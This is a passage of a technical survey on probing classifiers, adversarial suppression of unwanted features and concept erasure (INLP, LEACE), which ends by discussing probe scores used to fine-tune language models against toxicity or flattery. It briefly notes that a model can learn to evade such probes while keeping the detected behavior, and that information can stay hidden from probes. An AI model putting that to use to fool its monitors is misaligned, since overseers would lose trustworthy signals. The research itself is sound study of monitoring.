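The dataset contains 64,000 images, which show each of the 4,000 towers from 16 camera angles, with random variation in colors, textures and lighting. The split is 70% for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. The local and global labels always agree in the easy subset and always disagree in the hard subset.

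### Three baselines

Without influence from a probe, the network's accuracy depended heavily on which towers it was trained on. The table gives Fuchs and colleagues' results for predicting global stability.

| Training towers | Plainly stable | Leaning | Counterbalanced | Plainly unstable | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 99% | 94% | 94% | 97% | 96% |
| Easy only | 98% | 65% | 68% | 97% | 82% |
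| Hard only | 35% | 67% | 34% | 66% | 51% |

Training on all the towers worked well, although the error rate was still higher on hard towers (6%) than on easy ones (2%). Inception-v4 can therefore learn something close to the correct rule if the training data separate the two kinds of stability.

Local and global stability agree in easy towers, so training a network only on those does not favor the global rule over the local one. If the network had followed local stability alone, it would have misclassified every hard tower. It got about two thirds of them right, so its answers must have depended partly on both local and global stability. Fuchs and colleagues measure the dependence on the local cue as the correlation between the network's predictions and the local labels. When the four kinds of tower are equally common and the network predicts that about half are unstable, this correlation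 is close to the gap between easy and hard accuracy. For the network trained on easy towers, that is about 0.31.

The network trained on hard towers failed differently. It classified 65% to 67% of the towers in each of the four categories as unstable, so its answers were almost unrelated to either kind of stability. In its training data, the correct answer was always the opposite of the local label. It could have classified every new hard tower correctly by reversing the local cue, but it did not learn that shortcut either.

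### Reading and promoting

In the analytic experiment, Fuchs and colleagues attached probes with λ = 0 to many layers of a network trained to predict global stability. The probes learned to predict whether the tower was globally stable, whether it was locally stable, and at which contact between blocks a global failure began. Accuracy on all three tasks rose through most of the network. Accuracy on local stability peaked at a late module, 7a, and then declined, while accuracy on the other two kept improving.

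Fuchs and colleagues concluded that local stability was probably a nuisance factor for the main task and that the place of failure was probably a useful supplement to it. The decline is consistent with later layers discarding a cue that the correct answer does not need. But the readings could not show how much the network relied on local stability. The baselines gave stronger evidence of reliance, because their accuracy fell when the local cue suggested the wrong answer. The pattern across layers may also be specific to Inception-v4. They warn that networks with residual connections, which carry earlier activations forward, could give very different results.

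For the auxiliary experiment, they returned to the network trained only on hard towers, which had an accuracy of 51%, and added a probe that predicted where the tower would fail. A positive λ raised accuracy to as much as 90%. Accuracy improved substantially for λ between 0.5 and 16, so the method did not need precise tuning. Smaller weights had too little effect, and with much larger ones the supplemental task dominated the main one and accuracy fell back to chance.

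The network averaged 90% over equal numbers of easy and hard towers, so it must have scored at least 80% on the easy ones, even though it saw none in training. A reversed local cue would have scored 0% on them, so the network must have learned something closer to the physical rule. It did so because predicting which contact fails requires judging the weight above each contact, whereas the main label records only whether the tower falls. The two labels also overlap, since a point of failure implies that the tower falls. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of a more detailed version of the main label, and a less closely related task might help less.

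### Suppressing the local cue

In the adversarial experiment, the main network learned to predict global stability from easy towers only, and the probe learned to predict local stability from all four kinds. Fuchs and colleagues were considering cases where local labels are easier to obtain than global ones. As λ became more negative, accuracy on hard towers rose from 66% to 88%, while accuracy on easy towers stayed high.

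They then repeated the sweep with a positive λ, using the same images and labels. Accuracy improved slightly on easy towers but fell on hard ones. The two kinds of stability were identical in the main task's training data, so the output layer could use features of either. The positive λ made local features stronger and easier to use, and the network relied on them more.

The positive weight also served as a control. The probe's training images included hard towers, which the main task never used, so the network might have improved just from seeing more varied images. If so, it should have improved whether the weight was positive or negative. The two signs had opposite effects, which rules out image variety as the main explanation.

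However, some of the improvement may have come from the extra towers giving the encoder information about the hard towers' global labels. On a hard tower, the local label is the opposite of the global one, so when Fuchs and colleagues flipped the local label to train the encoder, it became the correct answer to the main task. On easy towers the flipped label was wrong, but the main loss pushed the encoder towards the correct answer. Comparing positive and negative weights cannot test this explanation, because a positive weight pushes the encoder towards the wrong answer on hard towers.

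The probe's data must include hard towers for the test to be useful, because the local and global labels are the same on easy towers, so an encoder cannot suppress one and keep the other. Adversarial training can remove this bias only if someone has identified the nuisance factor and has labelled examples in which it disagrees with the main label. Finding the best λ also requires some hard towers with global labels.

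### Why a probe can do worse than chance

The adversarial gains disappeared when the magnitude of λ reached about 10. Accuracy on the main task began to fall, which Fuchs and colleagues attribute to training that prioritized making the encoder's features less useful to the probe over improving the main task. The correlation between the network's predictions and the local labels, which had been falling, rose again.

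By then, the encoder had pushed the probe's accuracy below 50%. An encoder can bring a probe down to 50% by giving the two kinds of tower similar activations. To push it lower, the encoder has to identify the locally unstable towers and give them the activations that the probe associates with stable ones. This requires the encoder to extract local stability, which anyone could then recover by reversing the probe's answers.

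Plain gradient reversal has the same problem, which the uniform target avoids. A below-chance score is also likely to be temporary, because the probe can flip its predictions, as Tzeng and colleagues pointed out.

### Hints on handwritten digits

Fuchs and colleagues ran two simpler experiments with the MNIST digits, in which they supplied a hint about the correct digit. They varied the share of training examples in which the hint was correct. In the test data, the hint was unrelated to the digit.

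In one experiment, the image and the hint had separate encoders. The hint was a list of ten numbers, with a 1 in the position of the suggested digit and 0 elsewhere, and its encoder multiplied the list by a single trainable weight. The probe read this encoded hint. With perfect hints and no adversarial pressure, the network relied on the hint and not the image. It learned to classify the image instead when λ was negative enough. More accurate hints required a more negative λ.

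The hint encoder was simple enough to show the difference between removing a property and making it harder to read. Reducing its weight from 1 to 0 removes the hint, but reducing it to 0.01 still leaves one non-zero entry in the list, in the same position. A probe that has not adjusted to the change may do badly, but one with weights 100 times as large can recover the hint perfectly.

The other experiment encoded the hint as bright pixels in the image itself. The main network was a two-layer perceptron, and the probe read its first hidden layer, which held information about both the hint and the digit. A positive λ lowered test accuracy, as expected, because the hint was useless in the test. A moderately negative λ raised accuracy, but the gains soon shrank as λ became more negative, because the encoder began to suppress information about the digit too.

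Fuchs and colleagues tried to prevent this conflict by using 100 hints, each linked to one digit. With only ten hints, a perfect hint would carry the same information as the main label, so the encoder could not suppress one without the other. Using 100 reduces the conflict but does not remove it. If each digit has ten hints, a layer that identifies the digit lets a probe guess a perfect hint with 10% accuracy, compared with 1% by chance. The encoder can discard which of the ten hints appeared without harming the main task, but to reduce the probe's accuracy to 1% it must also discard the digit.

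### The recovery test

The adversarial probe had low accuracy on the towers, either because the encoder had discarded local stability or because it had only made it harder to read. To find out which, Fuchs and colleagues trained a network adversarially for 120 epochs (passes through the training data), froze it, and kept training the probe. The probe's accuracy on local stability returned to the level that an analytic probe reached on a network with no adversarial training.

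The layer had therefore kept the property in a form that a two-layer probe could read as well as ever. Fuchs and colleagues suggest that the encoder kept changing its activations during training, so that the probe was always adjusting to a form that had already changed. They cite *The Numerics of GANs* (2017), which reports that adversarial training often fails to converge, even on simple examples, without extensive tuning.

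A game with two numbers shows how this can happen. One player controls e and tries to lower the product e·p, and the other controls p and tries to raise it. The solution is e = p = 0. If they start at e = 1 and p = 0 and both take gradient steps of size 0.1, the next positions are (1, 0.1) and (0.99, 0.2). Each step increases the squared distance from the solution by 1%, so the players slowly spiral away from it. *The Numerics of GANs* proposes a modified update, called consensus optimization, that made the losses almost constant in its experiments. Fuchs and colleagues expected more stable training to improve adversarial probes too.

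If local stability was still in the layer, its removal can't explain the improvement on hard towers. Fuchs and colleagues argue that the shifting made the property harder for both the probe and the decoder to read, so the decoder relied on it less. An output layer that is also being trained would get little lasting benefit from a cue whose form keeps changing.

Alternatively, adversarial training might have moved local stability into a form that only a non-linear classifier could use. The decoder was a single linear layer, while the probe had a hidden layer, so the property could then be hidden from the decoder even when the activations were not moving. Repeating the recovery test with a linear probe would help to tell these explanations apart.

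### Both signs in speech recognition

Block towers were an extreme case, because Fuchs and colleagues built the training data to make the nuisance factor misleading. *To Reverse the Gradient or Not* (2018) compared the two signs on an ordinary task, turning speech into text, with a probe that predicted who was speaking. Either sign could plausibly help, because recognizing a speaker and recognizing words may require some of the same features, but a good transcription should not depend on the speaker.

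The main network had 17 convolutional layers and learned from about 81.5 hours of speech by 283 people. The probe read the activations after layer 2, 8 or 15 and combined them over time into one prediction per recording. The positive weight was 0.5 throughout, while the negative weight went gradually from 0 to -0.2. Because reversing the gradient from the start could make training diverge, the experimenters first trained the main network without the probe's gradient, then the probe alone, and then both together. They used the same three stages for the positive weight to keep the comparison fair.

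The table gives the percentage of words that each network got wrong.

| Sign of λ | Probe after layer | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No probe | | 9.7% | 5.9% |
| Positive | 2 | 9.9% | 5.8% |
| Positive | 8 | 9.8% | 5.9% |
| Positive | 15 | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Negative | 2 | 9.9% | 5.7% |
| Negative | 8 | 10.0% | 5.8% |
| Negative | 15 | 9.8% | 5.6% |

Both signs gave similar results. On the test set, five of the six networks with a probe made slightly fewer errors than the one without, but on the development set all six made slightly more. *To Reverse the Gradient or Not* suggests that both signs act as regularizers, since each further constrains the network's parameters. The differences are small and inconsistent between the two sets, so they could also be due to chance.

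The experimenters also trained new speaker classifiers on the activations of finished networks. Speakers were harder to identify from deeper layers in all the networks, including the one trained without a probe. Ordinary training had already made speakers harder to identify, which helps to explain why suppression achieved so little. This was probably because knowing who is talking is little help in predicting which words come next. In the easy towers, by contrast, local stability predicted the answer perfectly, so ordinary training favoured keeping that information.

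The experimenters also added about 35 hours of speech from 132 more people, with speaker labels but no transcriptions, much as Fuchs and colleagues had added towers with only local labels. They used a negative weight. The share of wrong letters on the test set fell to 4.6–4.7%, compared with 4.9% for the network without a probe, but the share of wrong words rose to 6.0–6.3%. The experimenters suggest that the language model used in decoding may have affected the word results, or that the corrected letters were in unimportant places.

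*Enhancing and Adversarial* (2022) also used speaker labels both to promote and to suppress speaker information, in a later type of speech network called a conformer. It introduced an adaptive gradient reversal layer, designed to make adversarial training stable and effective without tuning.

### Using the sweep to test reliance

In *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022) swept λ for a different purpose. They wanted to know whether a medical network's errors varied with patients' ages because the network relied on age. To find out, they made age more readable in some networks and less readable in others, then checked whether fairness changed as well.

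Their main example was a network that detects effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, from chest X-rays. They attached a probe that predicted age and tried 25 values of λ from negative to positive, with five training runs for each. After every run, they froze the network and fitted a fresh linear probe to measure how readable age was. With λ = 0, this probe's predictions were off by 11.9 years on average, compared with 13.6 for always guessing the average age and 6.4 for a whole network trained to predict age. They measured unfairness by how much the rates of correct detections and false alarms changed with age.

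They also resampled the training data to make a biased version, in which the average ages of patients with and without effusion differed by 11.2 years, and a balanced version, in which they were about the same. In networks trained on the biased data, unfairness fell as age became less readable, with a rank correlation of −0.67 between the fresh probe's error and unfairness. A strong negative λ roughly halved the unfairness and reduced overall performance only slightly. The correlation was weaker in the original data, at −0.22, and there was no significant relationship in the balanced data.

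How well a probe could predict age from a network was, by itself, a poor guide to the network's unfairness. Brown and colleagues compared networks from which the fresh probe predicted age about equally well, with an error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Performance differed by about 1.6% per decade of age for networks trained on balanced data, and by 47% for those trained on biased data.

The sweep can also show that a suspected cause is probably not the main one. In the data for a network that classifies skin conditions, patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others. Age was readable from the network, and the network's accuracy on acne varied with age. But making age more or less readable did not significantly change the unfairness. Brown and colleagues suggest other possible causes, such as acne looking different or being labelled less reliably in older patients. If so, suppressing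 age would be the wrong remedy.

Even where age was the cause, balancing the training data worked better than a negative weight. It made the X-ray networks fair without reducing their performance, just as Inception-v4 did best when it trained on all four kinds of tower. Balancing requires enough labelled examples of the unusual cases.

At the most negative weights, Brown and colleagues' fresh probes did little better than guessing the average age, whereas Fuchs and colleagues' probe recovered completely. The results are compatible because Brown and colleagues used a linear probe. The X-ray networks may have lost the information about age, or kept it in a form that a linear probe could not detect.

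## Whether adversarial training removes information or hides it (2018 to 2026)

When Fuchs and colleagues froze their block-tower network, the probe's accuracy on the suppressed property recovered completely. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) reports a similar test on networks trained to hide the race, gender or age of a tweet's author. Newly trained probes also recovered the property, though less accurately than from networks trained without an adversary.

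### Fresh probes on tweets

One main task was to tell positive from negative tweets, using emojis as the labels and deleting them from the text. The other was to tell whether a tweet had mentioned another user. The race labels were estimates based on the author's location and choice of words, while the gender and age labels came from people who checked the profiles of 436 users. Each training set had at least 160,000 tweets. Both the main label and the property (race, gender or age) were evenly split, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

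The encoder was a recurrent network, and the decoder and adversarial probe each had one hidden layer. After training with gradient reversal, Elazar and Goldberg fixed the encoder and trained a fresh probe of the same design as the adversarial one. In predicting race in the sentiment task, the adversarial probe was 49.0% accurate after 50 epochs, but the fresh probe reached 56.0% on the same tweets. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, the fresh probe reached 59.7%.

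| Main task | Property | Fresh probe, ordinary training | Fresh probe, adversarial training | Main accuracy, ordinary → adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% | 67.4% → 64.7% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% | 81.2% → 81.5% |
| Mentions | Gender | 60.1% | 58.5% | 77.5% → 75.6% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% | 74.7% → 72.5% |

Adversarial training reduced the fresh probe's advantage over guessing by 59% in the first row, but by only 16% for gender. The adversarial probe scored close to 50% in every row, so its score did not reflect these differences.

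Elazar and Goldberg then tried to strengthen the adversary. They gave the adversarial probe up to 8,000 hidden units instead of 300, varied the weight from 0.5 to 5, and used up to ten adversarial probes at once. The table shows how many percentage points the fresh probe's accuracy was from 50% for the best setting of each kind.

| Adversary | Race (sentiment) | Gender | Age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 6.0 | 8.5 | 7.3 |
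| Best larger hidden layer | 6.2 | 5.4 | 4.3 |
| Best other weight | 6.8 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| Five probes | 4.8 | 4.1 | 5.7 |

These results are optimistic because they come from the settings that leaked least, but no setting hid any of the properties completely, and none was best for all three. The strongest pressure also harmed the main task. At a weight of 5, the sentiment network never got above 50% on it, and a network trained with ten adversarial probes could not learn it at all.

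In a harder version of the sentiment data, race and sentiment were correlated. Elazar and Goldberg tested fresh probes on balanced data, so the probes could not predict race just by using sentiment. The fresh probe reached 73.5% accuracy after ordinary training and 60.6% after training with a standard adversary. Five adversarial probes reduced this to 58.6%, but every change to the weight or the hidden layer increased the leak.

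### Why the adversarial probe misses what a fresh one finds

The two probes had the same design, so a lack of capacity cannot fully explain the gap. Overfitting does not explain it either, because fresh probes would have failed on the training tweets if the encoder had hidden the property only there. Elazar and Goldberg trained fresh probes on 90% of the training data, and accuracy on the remaining 10% was still between 58.1% and 64.3%.

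As in the block-tower network, the adversarial probe has to learn from activations that keep changing. If an encoder stored the property in the sign of one unit and reversed the sign whenever the probe had learned to read it, the probe's accuracy could average 50%, but a new probe trained after the encoder stopped changing would reach 100%, no matter when that was.

A limited probe causes a different problem. The encoder receives a gradient only against the features that the probe is currently using, so training doesn't push it to remove others. This may be why using several probes with different starting values helped with all three properties. Information in rare words could survive in a similar way, because training seldom updates their vectors. Tweets for which fresh probes consistently identified the author's race did contain rarer words than tweets on which the probes disagreed. However,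 Elazar and Goldberg combined parts of a leaky network with parts of a better-protected one and found that most of the leak came from the recurrent part of the encoder, not from its word vectors.

Adversarial training may also never converge. The adversarial probe's accuracy fluctuated around 50% during training, and greater adversarial pressure made the main task unstable. Restarting the probe at intervals and giving it a head start on the encoder, both meant to fix an outdated probe, did not help. These experiments don't separate the possible causes, and several may have acted together.

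### What accuracy has to be lost

Even with a perfect adversary, hiding a property lowers accuracy if the property is related to the main label. The mutual-information argument expresses this loss in nats, while *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) expresses it in error rates.

Their example is the Adult census data, in which 31.0% of men and 11.3% of women earn more than $50,000. If a layer contains no information about gender, the decoder must answer "yes" equally often for men and women. Suppose it does so for 20% of each. It then gives too few men a "yes", so it is wrong about at least 11.0% of them, and it gives too many women one, so it is wrong about at least 8.7% of them. The two error rates add up to at least 19.7%, and any other common rate of "yes" answers gives the same minimum or a higher one. In general,

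error for group 0 + error for group 1 ≥ |p₀ − p₁|,

where p₀ and p₁ are the shares of each group whose correct answer is "yes". At least one group must therefore have an error rate of half the difference or more.

Zhao and Gordon also prove a version for imperfect removal, which subtracts D, the total variation distance between the two groups' activations, from the right-hand side. When the groups are the same size, the best possible probe has accuracy 50% + D/2. A network that predicted income perfectly would need D to be at least 19.7%, so some probe could identify gender from its activations with at least 59.8% accuracy.

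The bound does not explain the leaks in the balanced tweets, where the property was unrelated to the main label and the required loss was zero. It only partly explains what happened when Zhao and Gordon trained networks on the census data with increasing adversarial weights.

| Adversarial weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Difference in "yes" answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 points |
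| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 points |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 points |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 points |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 points |

The network without an adversary already made more errors than the bound requires, so it could become fairer with little added error. A weight of 5 removed most of the difference in "yes" answers and added 0.9 points to the overall error. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and made the network almost no fairer. The bound cannot explain this extra error, which looks more like the damage Fuchs and colleagues saw at very large weights.

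Because of the trade-off, *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) considers another goal, equal error rates for the two groups. That goal doesn't rule out a perfect classifier.

### When the probe uses the wrong feature

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, raise a more basic objection to both adversarial training and later deletion methods. These methods use a probe to find the property, so they will remove the wrong information if the probe relies partly on something else.

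Kumar and colleagues prove that a probe for a property may use other features even when they don't make it more accurate. In their favorable case, the main feature and the property occupy separate units, and a linear probe can make no errors using the property's units alone. Training with a logistic loss on such data gradually moves the probe towards the boundary with the widest margin, meaning the greatest distance to the nearest example. Only the nearest examples determine the margin, so if the main feature agrees with the property on those examples, using both features widens the margin.

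Four equally common activations are enough to show this. The property is present when the second unit is positive.

| Main feature | Property unit | Distance from boundary, property unit only | Distance from boundary, both units equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −1 | −1 | 1 | 1.41 |
| −1 | +3 | 3 | 1.41 |
| +1 | −3 | 3 | 1.41 |

Both probes classify every example correctly, but the second has the wider margin, so training favors it. Deleting the direction it uses moves the first two activations to (0, 0) and the others to (−2, 2) and (2, −2). A decoder that used only the main feature was right every time before the deletion, but can no longer tell the first two examples apart. The property is still partly readable from the other two. Fitting and deleting a second probe would reduce all four activations to zero.

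Kumar and colleagues' argument about adversarial training also relies on the margin. They compare an encoder that has removed the property with one that has mixed a little of it into the main feature. The probe can be equally accurate on both, but the mixed version gives the main task a wider margin. If the main-task and property labels agree on the hardest examples, and the property is informative enough there, the combined loss is lower for the encoder that keeps the property. The proof assumes a fixed network followed by one trainable linear layer, so it doesn't cover training a whole network.

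Kumar and colleagues' experiments had no such restriction. To measure a network's reliance on the property, they tested it on examples that reversed the usual link between the label and the property, and compared its accuracy with that of a network that had no chance to learn the link. A score of zero means that the two networks are equally accurate. On MultiNLI, where the task was to detect contradictions between sentences and the property was the presence of words such as "never", adversarial training lowered the score but left it well above zero. On two sets of tweets, it made no significant difference. They tried values of λ from 0.00001 to 2, and none brought the score to zero. Because λ also multiplied the probe's own loss, changing it affected the probe's training as well as the pressure on the encoder.

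Kumar and colleagues found that adversarial training on correlated data could even make networks that did not use the property begin to use it.

On MultiNLI, the probe's accuracy stopped falling at about the level that the main label alone would allow. Accuracy at that level doesn't prove that the property remains or that it has gone. For example, if the label and the property agree in 80% of examples, a probe that reads only the label is right 80% of the time, but a weakened trace of the property could give the same score.

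### Replacing the game with algebra

If the difficulty lies in the game, one answer is to edit the activations of a finished network instead. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced iterative nullspace projection, or INLP, which is the older deletion procedure used in *Amnesic Probing*:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Project the activations onto the probe's nullspace, the set of directions that have no effect on its output.
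3. Train a new linear probe on the result, and repeat until no linear probe does better than guessing.

"Null It Out" (2020) tested a method that repeatedly trains a linear probe and removes the direction it uses. The test used word vectors for the 7,500 words with the strongest male associations and the 7,500 with the strongest female ones. A linear probe could separate the two groups perfectly at first, but after 35 rounds of removal its accuracy was 49.3%. A probe with one hidden layer still reached 85.0%.

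INLP also depends on the probes that Kumar and colleagues criticize. When they applied INLP to networks that did not use the property being removed, accuracy on MultiNLI fell to chance at every level of correlation except zero. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic task, a network that had ignored sentence length began to depend on it partway through the procedure. This is another reason not to treat a drop in accuracy after INLP as proof that the network relied on the property.

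*Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection could hide gender from linear probes about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. This method, mean projection, deletes the direction between the average activations of the two groups. In the example with four activations, the averages are (0, 2) with the property and (0, −2) without it, so mean projection would delete the property unit and leave the main feature unchanged.

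Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that no linear probe can beat a constant answer, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. A convex loss, such as the logistic loss, is one whose curve never bends downwards. By Jensen's inequality, the average of such a loss over a class is at least the loss at the probe's average output. A linear probe's average output is its output at the class mean, so if all classes share a mean, the probe can't beat a constant answer equal to its output there. If the means differ, a probe that gives a small weight to the difference beats the best constant answer.

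Many edits make the means equal, and LEACE picks the one that changes the activations least on average:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − E[x])

The matrix W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps only the directions correlated with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result from the original activations removes their correlation with the property. For a yes-or-no property, this removes one direction. For parts of speech in BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas 20 rounds of INLP removed 360 and still left the property linearly readable.

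Because LEACE removes so little, it is a better test of whether a model relies on the erased information. Belrose and colleagues used it to erase part-of-speech information at every layer of the language model LLaMA 7B, and the model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69.

### Equal averages, and a property in plain view

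The guarantee covers only linear probes. The earlier example of two units, each a random +1 or −1, shows what it misses. Let a be the first unit, and let the property t be +1 if the two units agree and −1 if they don't. The activations are then

z = (a, a·t)

Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE would change nothing. The best linear probe has a loss of ln 2 (about 0.693), the same as guessing, while a probe with both weights set to 1 has a loss of 0.910. Yet multiplying the two units recovers the property exactly, because a·a·t = t.

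Even for linear probes, the guarantee covers loss, not accuracy. A linear rule that answers +1 only when the two units add up to more than 1 is right in three of the four cases. Training with the logistic loss would not find this rule, because it minimizes that loss rather than the number of errors.

*Shielded Representations* (2023) extends INLP by using the gradients of a non-linear probe to choose how to move each activation. But Belrose and colleagues point out that a property hidden from one type of non-linear probe can often still be read by another. They conjecture that no general method can hide a property from every non-linear probe without destroying other information, unless it uses detailed knowledge of how the data arose. In the worst case, a layer could store the property in encrypted form.

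A property can also be hidden in the population as a whole but readable within part of it. Ravfogel and colleagues had noticed that a set of biographies might conceal gender overall while still revealing it among nurses. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that this is unavoidable when the property is related to the main label. Let m₁ and m₀ be the mean activations for examples labelled "yes" and "no", and let π₁ and π₀ be the shares of "yes" labels among examples with and without the property. If the property makes no difference to the mean within either label, the means with and without it differ by

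(π₁ − π₀)(m₁ − m₀).

LEACE makes this overall difference zero. If the label and the property are related, π₁ − π₀ is not zero. A layer with no information about the property within either label would then need m₁ = m₀, and no linear decoder could predict the label from it. If a linear decoder can still predict the label after LEACE, the layer must therefore contain information about the property within at least one label.

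He and colleagues found such leaks in all four image models they tested on photographs of celebrities. They also studied chest X-rays, where the main task was to detect a collapsed lung and the property was whether the patient had a chest tube, a common treatment. After LEACE, a probe that saw only the activations predicted the tube less well than the diagnosis alone would. The tube was still detectable among patients with the same diagnosis, so a hospital would have been wrong to take the probe's result as proof of privacy. Chance accuracy from a linear probe on the data used to fit LEACE would have been even weaker evidence, because LEACE guarantees that result.

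Their alternative, TC-LEACE, equalizes the means within each label. On the X-rays, it recovered most of the accuracy that a linear decoder had lost with LEACE, and it leaked at most slightly more than LEACE within each diagnosis. Someone who knows the diagnosis can still use it to guess whether there was a tube.

### A property that became faint

Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, studied suppression in a network small enough to trace each feature's contribution. The network compressed 16 features, each present in 10% of inputs, into four hidden units and then reconstructed them. After ordinary training, they penalized the network for reconstructing one feature, B, while still training it to reconstruct the other 15. They used no adversarial probe, so the experiment concerns how suppressing an output affects a hidden layer.

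They then trained fresh probes to detect B from the hidden units. One was linear, and the other combined many decision trees, which can pick up non-linear patterns. The table gives the average AUROC over 30 networks that initially stored B and another feature in opposite directions.

| What they trained | Linear probe | Tree probe | Tree probe, noise added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder only, encoder fixed | 0.867 | 0.931 | 0.915 |
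| Encoder and decoder | 0.511 | 0.722 | 0.502 |
| Both, for the other 15 outputs only | 0.508 | 0.718 | 0.506 |
| The same, with B absent from the inputs | 0.702 | 0.927 | 0.915 |
| Both, for B's output only | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.923 |

With the encoder fixed, the network stopped outputting B although the hidden units had not changed. Once the encoder could change, the linear probe could barely detect B, but the tree probe still detected it fairly often, so B had not been removed. Adding noise 10% as large as the typical hidden activation barely affected the tree probe when the encoder was fixed, but reduced its score to chance after the encoder had changed.

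The third row shows that B's contribution shrank even without the penalty on B. B shared four units with 15 other features and did not help predict them, so it only interfered with their reconstruction. Training the model to reconstruct those features reduced the size of B's contribution from 0.2 to 0.0025. When B was absent from the inputs, its contribution stayed at 0.2.

Editing the hidden units with LEACE reduced detection of B to chance, but it more than doubled the error on the feature stored in the opposite direction, because both lay on the line that LEACE deleted. These are tiny networks with independent, artificial features, and Samanta and colleagues don't claim that language models behave the same way.

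### What each test can establish, and when reduced reliance is enough

Finding a property is stronger evidence than failing to find it, because another probe might succeed.

| Test | What success shows | What failure leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial probe during training | This probe can read the property at that moment | A fresh probe may read it easily |
| Fresh linear probe | The property is linearly readable | It may have a non-linear form, or be readable only within one main label |
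| Fresh non-linear probe | The layer holds information about the property | A different probe, or more training data, may find it |
| Fresh probe within each main label | The layer reveals more than the label does | The limits of the chosen probe still apply |
| Changing the property in the input | The output relies on the property | The hidden layers may still hold it |

A probe's accuracy on held-out data must also exceed the accuracy of predicting from the main label alone, except in tests that hold that label fixed or change the input.

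Kumar and colleagues argue that recovering a property with a probe after adversarial training does not by itself mean the training has failed, since a network can hold a property without using it. The block-tower network became much better at hard towers even though the probe could still recover local stability. If people will see only a network's outputs, it may be enough to test whether the network relies on the property in cases where the property and the label disagree. If a hospital shares activations, recovery of the property by any probe is a breach. Someone who wants to monitor a language model, as in the larger experiments of 2026, may prefer the property to stay readable.

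Reduced reliance on information may not survive later changes to the network. In the small networks with a fixed encoder, restoring a single number in the decoder to its earlier value raised the AUROC of B's output from 0.504 to 0.820. Belrose and colleagues saw reliance partly return in a classifier that predicted people's professions from their biographies. LEACE reduced the typical difference between men and women in how often the classifier recognized their profession, from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the classifier to the edited activations raised its accuracy from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the difference rose back to 0.158.

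## Probe scores as a training signal for language models (2024 to 2026)

Researchers who use probes to change how language models behave mostly train the probe first, whereas adversarial training usually trains the probe and the encoder together. These researchers fit the probe to an unwanted property, such as toxicity, flattery or false claims, and then fine-tune the model using the probe's score as a training signal. Only the probe's training needs labels, because the trained probe can score any text the model reads or writes. The main risk is that the model can learn to evade the probe while keeping the behavior it was meant to detect.

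### Why a positive weight can suppress

In Fuchs and colleagues' rule, λ multiplies the probe's loss, which is high when the probe is wrong. In the newer work, λ usually multiplies the probe's score, which is high when the probe detects the property. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write the quantity that training reduces as

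R(θ) + λ·ω(θ), with λ ≥ 0,

where R is the loss on the main task and ω measures how strongly the unwanted property appears. Lowering this sum lowers the score, so the probe suppresses its property even though λ is positive.

The two methods also have different goals. Suppose a probe's logit is +2 for toxic texts and −2 for harmless ones. An encoder that defeats an adversarial probe gives toxic and harmless texts the same logit, so no threshold can separate them. A penalty on the score lowers the logit for every text. If it subtracts 6 from each, the logits become −4 and −8. The frozen probe, with its boundary at 0, classifies everything as harmless, but a boundary at −6 still separates the two kinds. The AUROC is still 1, because it depends only on the ranking.

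The form of the score also affects the strength of the training signal. If the penalty is the probe's probability σ, its gradient with respect to the logit is σ(1 − σ), which is 0.25 when the probe is undecided and about 0.01 when σ is 0.99. The signal is therefore weakest on the texts that the probe flags most confidently, as with plain gradient reversal. A penalty on the logit itself gives an equally strong signal on every text, even after the text has crossed the decision boundary.

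### Three routes from the score to the weights

The most direct route adds the score to the training loss. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, did this while training a model to predict the next token in a fixed set of texts:

L = L_LM + λ·p(h)

Here L_LM is the ordinary prediction loss, h is the average activation at one layer, and p(h) is the frozen probe's estimated probability that the text is toxic. The gradient runs back through the probe into h and the layers that produce it. Because the texts come from a dataset, the model can lower the penalty only by changing its activations on those texts.

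Wehner and Fritz also used the probe to label preference pairs. Their model wrote five replies to each prompt. The reply with the lowest toxicity score, y⁺, became the preferred one, and the reply with the highest, y⁻, became the rejected one. They then trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), whose loss is −log σ(m), where

m = β·[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))].

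Here π is the probability that the model in training gives a reply, π₀ is the probability under the starting model, and the constant β was 0.1. The loss is the logistic loss with m as the logit. It falls as the preferred reply becomes more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. The gradient passes through the probabilities of the two replies, not through the probe. The probe's scores only determine which reply is labelled preferred and which rejected, so a pair with scores of 0.49 and 0.51 counts as much as one with scores of 0.01 and 0.99.

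In reinforcement learning, the score becomes part of the reward. The model writes replies, each reply receives a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded replies more likely. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, give the correction for an unwanted property as

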